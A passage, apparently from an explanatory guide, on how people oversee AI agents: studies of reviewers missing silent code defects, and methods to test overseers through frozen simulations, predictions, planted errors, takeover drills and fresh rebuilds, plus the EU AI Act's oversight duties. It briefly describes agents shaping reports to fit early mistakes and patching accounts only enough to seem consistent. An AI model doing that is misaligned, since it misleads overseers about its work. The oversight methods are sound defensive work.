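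Seventy-one attempts at tasks with a silent defect produced usable results. In 65 of these, the participant did some checking beyond the required test, but only 28 attempts ended with the defect fixed.

| How far the participant got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory test | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a real requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
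| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the program had to combine a gym member's charges, refunds and cancellations into a total, but the agent's code ignored refunds. The agent could easily miss this when asked to "check" the code, and a sensible test with a cancelled charge could miss it too. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should be zero.

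Dissanayake and colleagues write in their conclusion that participants "never produced the one piece of evidence" that would have exposed a silent defect. This was true of 34 of the 43 failures. In the other nine, participants had the evidence but misread it or could not repair the code.

Participants also rated their confidence in each solution from 1 to 5, and in 79 percent of the failures they gave a 4 or 5. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 on all six silent-defect tasks, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8 percent to 75 percent. The researchers showed participants their results after the first three tasks, but average confidence on silent-defect tasks only fell from 4.17 to 4.09.

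After that feedback, participants fixed 51 percent of silent defects in the second round, up from 28 percent in the first. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks dealt with the task's actual requirements, and participants recognised more of the defects that the checks exposed. Every participant got the feedback, so practice alone may explain the gain. Programming skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

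The researchers looked for outward signs of good checking and found few. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably indicate whether someone was checking well. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught a defect and 5.8 when they missed it, but they probably spent part of the extra time on the repair. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their ratings of confidence. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. A team leader could therefore learn something by asking the engineer whether she checked a report more or less carefully than usual.

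A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

These were short laboratory exercises, and one participant said they felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The engineer might check a real outage more carefully, but she has forty-nine other reports to read that week.

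### Shortcuts at work

Professional developers describe similar habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most used agents daily, thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers rarely watched an agent work and put much of their effort in beforehand, by limiting what it could do, drafting a plan with it and splitting the work into small pieces.

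When they reviewed the results, they relied on four shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, and they treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when a subject was new to them.

The engineer could easily do the same with an outage report. She might accept the agent's search plan without opening the list of files it read, or treat the shop's recovery as proof that the explanation was right.

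Someone who defers to the agent on an unfamiliar subject is badly placed to notice its mistakes. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit".

Another developer felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, but agreement is weak evidence if the agents make the same errors. A third developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on this developer in meetings to know exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, which is reasonable for small tasks that are easy to undo. Their interviews with early adopters, most of them at one company, can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many errors developers miss by using them.

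### Testing the overseer directly

A team can learn more by giving the overseer a task that requires understanding. Each of the following tests misses something different.

| Test | What the overseer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen simulation | Answers questions about the situation with the screens blank | Whether she knows where to look things up |
| Prediction | Says what will happen before she reads the next report | Lucky or easy guesses |
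| Change of mind | Names the evidence that would make her drop the account | Whether she would recognise that evidence |
| Seeded errors | Reviews reports that contain known mistakes | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Takeover | Explains and fixes an incident without the AI | Whether she is following today's situation |

To use Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers first work out what an operator needs to know. They then freeze a simulation at random moments, hide the displays, and ask the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains that people questioned only after the simulation forget things, reconstruct events and generalise too much.

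Self-ratings of awareness are easier to collect, but in most of the studies that Endsley reviewed in 2020, they did not correlate significantly with answers to such questions. She thinks they mostly reflect confidence and workload. Endsley has an interest in promoting her own method, but the flat confidence ratings in Dissanayake's experiment are consistent with her conclusion.

The engineer's team leader could stop an outage drill at a random minute, close the agent's report, and ask her which servers are failing, why, and how the evening's traffic will affect them. He should check her answers against the drill's script or the logs, because she could match the agent's report perfectly just by having read it. She may also forget a number that she could look up in seconds. A related method, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the displays on and times each answer.

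**A prediction** needs no simulation, but it has to be hard to get right without understanding the situation. If the shop has an outage on one day in twenty, an engineer who always predicts a quiet day will be right 95 percent of the time without understanding anything. She should predict something on which the rival explanations disagree. Suppose the hosting company replaces the disk that probably caused Tuesday's outage. Friday's sale should then pass without timeouts if the disk was the cause, but the timeouts should return if the cause was a surge of customers.

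The team can score each prediction by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an overseer says there is a 90 percent chance that a sale will be quiet, and it is, her score is (1 − 0.9)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.01. A colleague who said 60 percent scores 0.16. One result could be luck, so the team should compare averages over several dozen predictions. The overseer also has to write down her predictions before the agent offers a forecast, or the score may measure the agent's understanding instead of hers.

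**Asking an overseer what would change her mind** takes a minute. A good answer names specific evidence, such as "no unreadable blocks in the disk's error log", rather than "strong evidence against it". But she may name the right evidence and still explain it away, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the hot drain pipe. The team should therefore write her answer into the report, with the name of someone who will look for that evidence.

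**A takeover drill** tests whether people can still do the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three things oversight can achieve, each more demanding than the last: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. Even taking over requires enough situation awareness to do so safely.

The team could replay an old outage and switch the agent off halfway through, leaving the engineer with its latest report and the raw logs. The leader should record how long the engineer takes to restore service and, separately, whether she finds the cause, because restarting the servers may end an outage that nobody understands. Since diagnostic skill fades without practice, everyone on the rota should take a turn. If the same senior engineer solves every drill, the team has no capable overseer when that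 person is on holiday.

### Twenty planted errors

A seeded error is a mistake that someone plants in a report to see whether the overseer finds it. A colleague takes a report that has passed a full review, changes a key claim, records the change, and puts the report in the overseer's ordinary queue. He tells her about the error as soon as she has made her decision, before anyone acts on the report. The team should know that planted errors exist, but not where they are.

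If the overseers find 9 of 20 planted errors over several months, their catch rate is 45 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 23 to 68 percent by the exact binomial method. If they find 13 of the next 20, the interval for that batch is 41 to 85 percent, and the apparent improvement could easily be chance. To know the rate to within about ten points, the team would need around a hundred planted errors, which would take about two years at one a week.

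The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the same reports contained:

real errors in the reports ≈ real errors found ÷ catch rate

Suppose the overseers found six errors that nobody had planted.

| Catch rate for real errors | Estimated real errors in the reports | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (top of the interval) | 9 | 3 |
| 45% (the measured rate) | 13 | 7 |
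| 23% (bottom of the interval) | 26 | 20 |
| 10% (if real errors are much harder to find) | 60 | 54 |

The six errors are a small sample, so the true uncertainty is wider than this. Even if the overseers had found no real errors, the reports could still contain several. If there were five, overseers with a 45 percent catch rate would miss all of them 5 percent of the time.

The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may well be harder. When an agent makes a mistake early in its analysis, it tends to write the rest of the report to fit. A colleague who plants a mistake by changing one sentence leaves the others as they were, and some of them may contradict it. He can plant only mistakes he can think of, and the engineer, who works on the same systems, will probably think of many of the same ones. She may also read more carefully because she knows about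 the test.

Planted errors can also be harder if the colleague picks an obscure detail that no sensible reviewer would check. The catch rate depends heavily on which error is planted. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants fixed the faulty refunds in 9 of 12 attempts. In another task, the code merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended, and participants fixed that in only 1 of 12. A team that planted only one of these kinds of error would get a very misleading catch rate.

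The best source of realistic errors is the team's list of mistakes that got past every checker. The colleague can also have an agent rewrite the whole report around the false claim so that it stays coherent. Sometimes he should delete an important fact instead of adding a false one. He should also count how often the engineer disputes correct claims, since someone who disputed everything would find all twenty errors.

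### When to abandon an account

An overseer who finds a mistake will usually ask the agent to correct it. That is fine for a misspelled server name, but when the fault is deeper, the agent may change only enough to make its account consistent again and keep everything it chose to fit the old version. Four signs justify setting the account aside and going back to the raw record.

**The account explains anomalies away one by one.** Suppose three odd readings would each have a 30 percent chance of appearing if the account were true. If they are independent, the chance of seeing all three is 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7 percent. A rival explanation that started with only a 5 percent chance, but made all three together 80 percent likely, would now have a chance of

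(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.027) = 61 percent

Each excuse may sound reasonable, so the engineer should keep a running list of them. Three unrelated excuses is a sensible point to stop, though the number is a judgement call.

**A key claim fails.** If the configuration change at 02:04 turns out to have altered some other setting, the explanation no longer identifies what caused the checkout failure. An agent may then propose another way that the same change caused the failure. The engineer should treat this as a new hypothesis with no evidence yet, because the agent selected the other log lines while working from the old explanation.

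**New data change the main actor or the motive.** The investigators of the Hugging Face attack rewrote much of their report when fuller records arrived. In the shop's case, the hosting company might admit that it moved the database to another machine at 13:50 on Tuesday, eight minutes before the release that the agent blamed. The agent would then have spent its time investigating the wrong cause, and adding a sentence about the move would not be enough, because there would still be relevant records it had never opened.

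**The overseer can't state a rival explanation.** Without one, she can't tell whether the evidence supports the AI's account over any other, so her approval means little. This isn't evidence that the account is false. She should first spend ten minutes with a colleague trying to think of a rival. If neither can, and a mistake would do serious harm, someone else should start again from the logs.

A team can also start again too readily, as the "vagabond" residents in Rudolph's study did. It can keep the old account as a working assumption for day-to-day decisions while someone rebuilds it, as long as those decisions are easy to reverse. These rules come from accidents and investigations, not from a trial, so a team should adjust them as it learns how often a rebuild changes the answer.

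### Who should rebuild it, and from what

The engineer who approved the account is a poor choice to rebuild it, because she already has its story in mind and may want to defend her decision. A better choice is someone who knows the shop's systems but has not read the report. A newcomer can still miss the problem, as one did at Three Mile Island before another found the leak. Someone with different training, such as a database specialist, is less likely to share the first reader's assumptions.

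That person needs the facts without the interpretation.

| Provide at the start | Withhold until there is a written explanation |
|---|---|
| Raw logs, including those the agent did not open | The agent's account and the log lines it selected |
| What people changed during the incident, and when | The cause that colleagues favour |
| Known faults in clocks and sensors | The anomalies that the old account could not explain |
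| Any continuing danger to the shop | The names of those who approved the account |

Withholding the anomalies, the least obvious choice, makes a useful test possible. If the new explanation accounts for anomalies its author didn't know about, that is much better evidence for it than if she had built it to fit them. But she will probably find some of them herself in the logs, and anything that affects safety must go in the first column.

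She may need an agent to search the logs. It should start without the first agent's notes or prompts, and preferably run on a model from another company. Once she has written her explanation and at least one alternative, the team can open the old account and compare the key claims. If neither account holds up, the team should record the cause as unknown and watch for the outage to return, instead of choosing the more convincing account.

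### Time, authority and staffing

All this takes working hours that somebody has to provide. For a team with fifty incidents a week, the cost might look like this:

| Task | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Three two-hour reviews | 6 |
| One planted error, including the discussion afterwards | 1 |
| A two-hour takeover drill for three people every four weeks | 1.5 |
| One eight-hour rebuild every four weeks | 2 |
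| Total | 10.5 |

That is about a quarter of one person's job. If the manager adds it to a full workload, the engineer will probably go back to skimming. Several of the twelve people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less when they were in a hurry.

Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to assign oversight explicitly, train the overseers, and give them time and clear responsibilities. They also distinguish correcting a single output from monitoring how a system performs over weeks or months. The engineer can correct individual outputs, but someone else should keep the results of the planted errors and drills, since she has an interest in a good score. That person also needs the authority to change the agent or the staffing when the results are bad.

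The engineer needs her own authority to keep an incident open, delay a fix that depends on a doubtful explanation, and demand records. After Tuesday's outage, she had to wait a day for the hosting company to send the disk's error log. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to incident records and independent review, which the shop could write into its hosting contract. They warn that overseers without such powers become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing. One practical check is to ask whether anyone has reopened an approved report in the past year, and how their manager responded.

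If all six engineers read every report, nobody is left who can start a rebuild fresh. The team could have one person on each shift not read the agent's accounts of serious incidents until the first review is over. Small teams may have to borrow someone from another department.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these conditions a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

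- understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output in place of one's own search for evidence
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must themselves assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

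None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under EU product safety law. An agent that explains outages at an online shop would probably not count as high-risk.

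*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. Dissanayake's results partly support this criticism. Participants knew the supplied checks were incomplete, but many still relied on them or on equally weak tests of their own, so awareness of the problem is probably not enough. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, but a regulator or employer could ask for planted-error test results.
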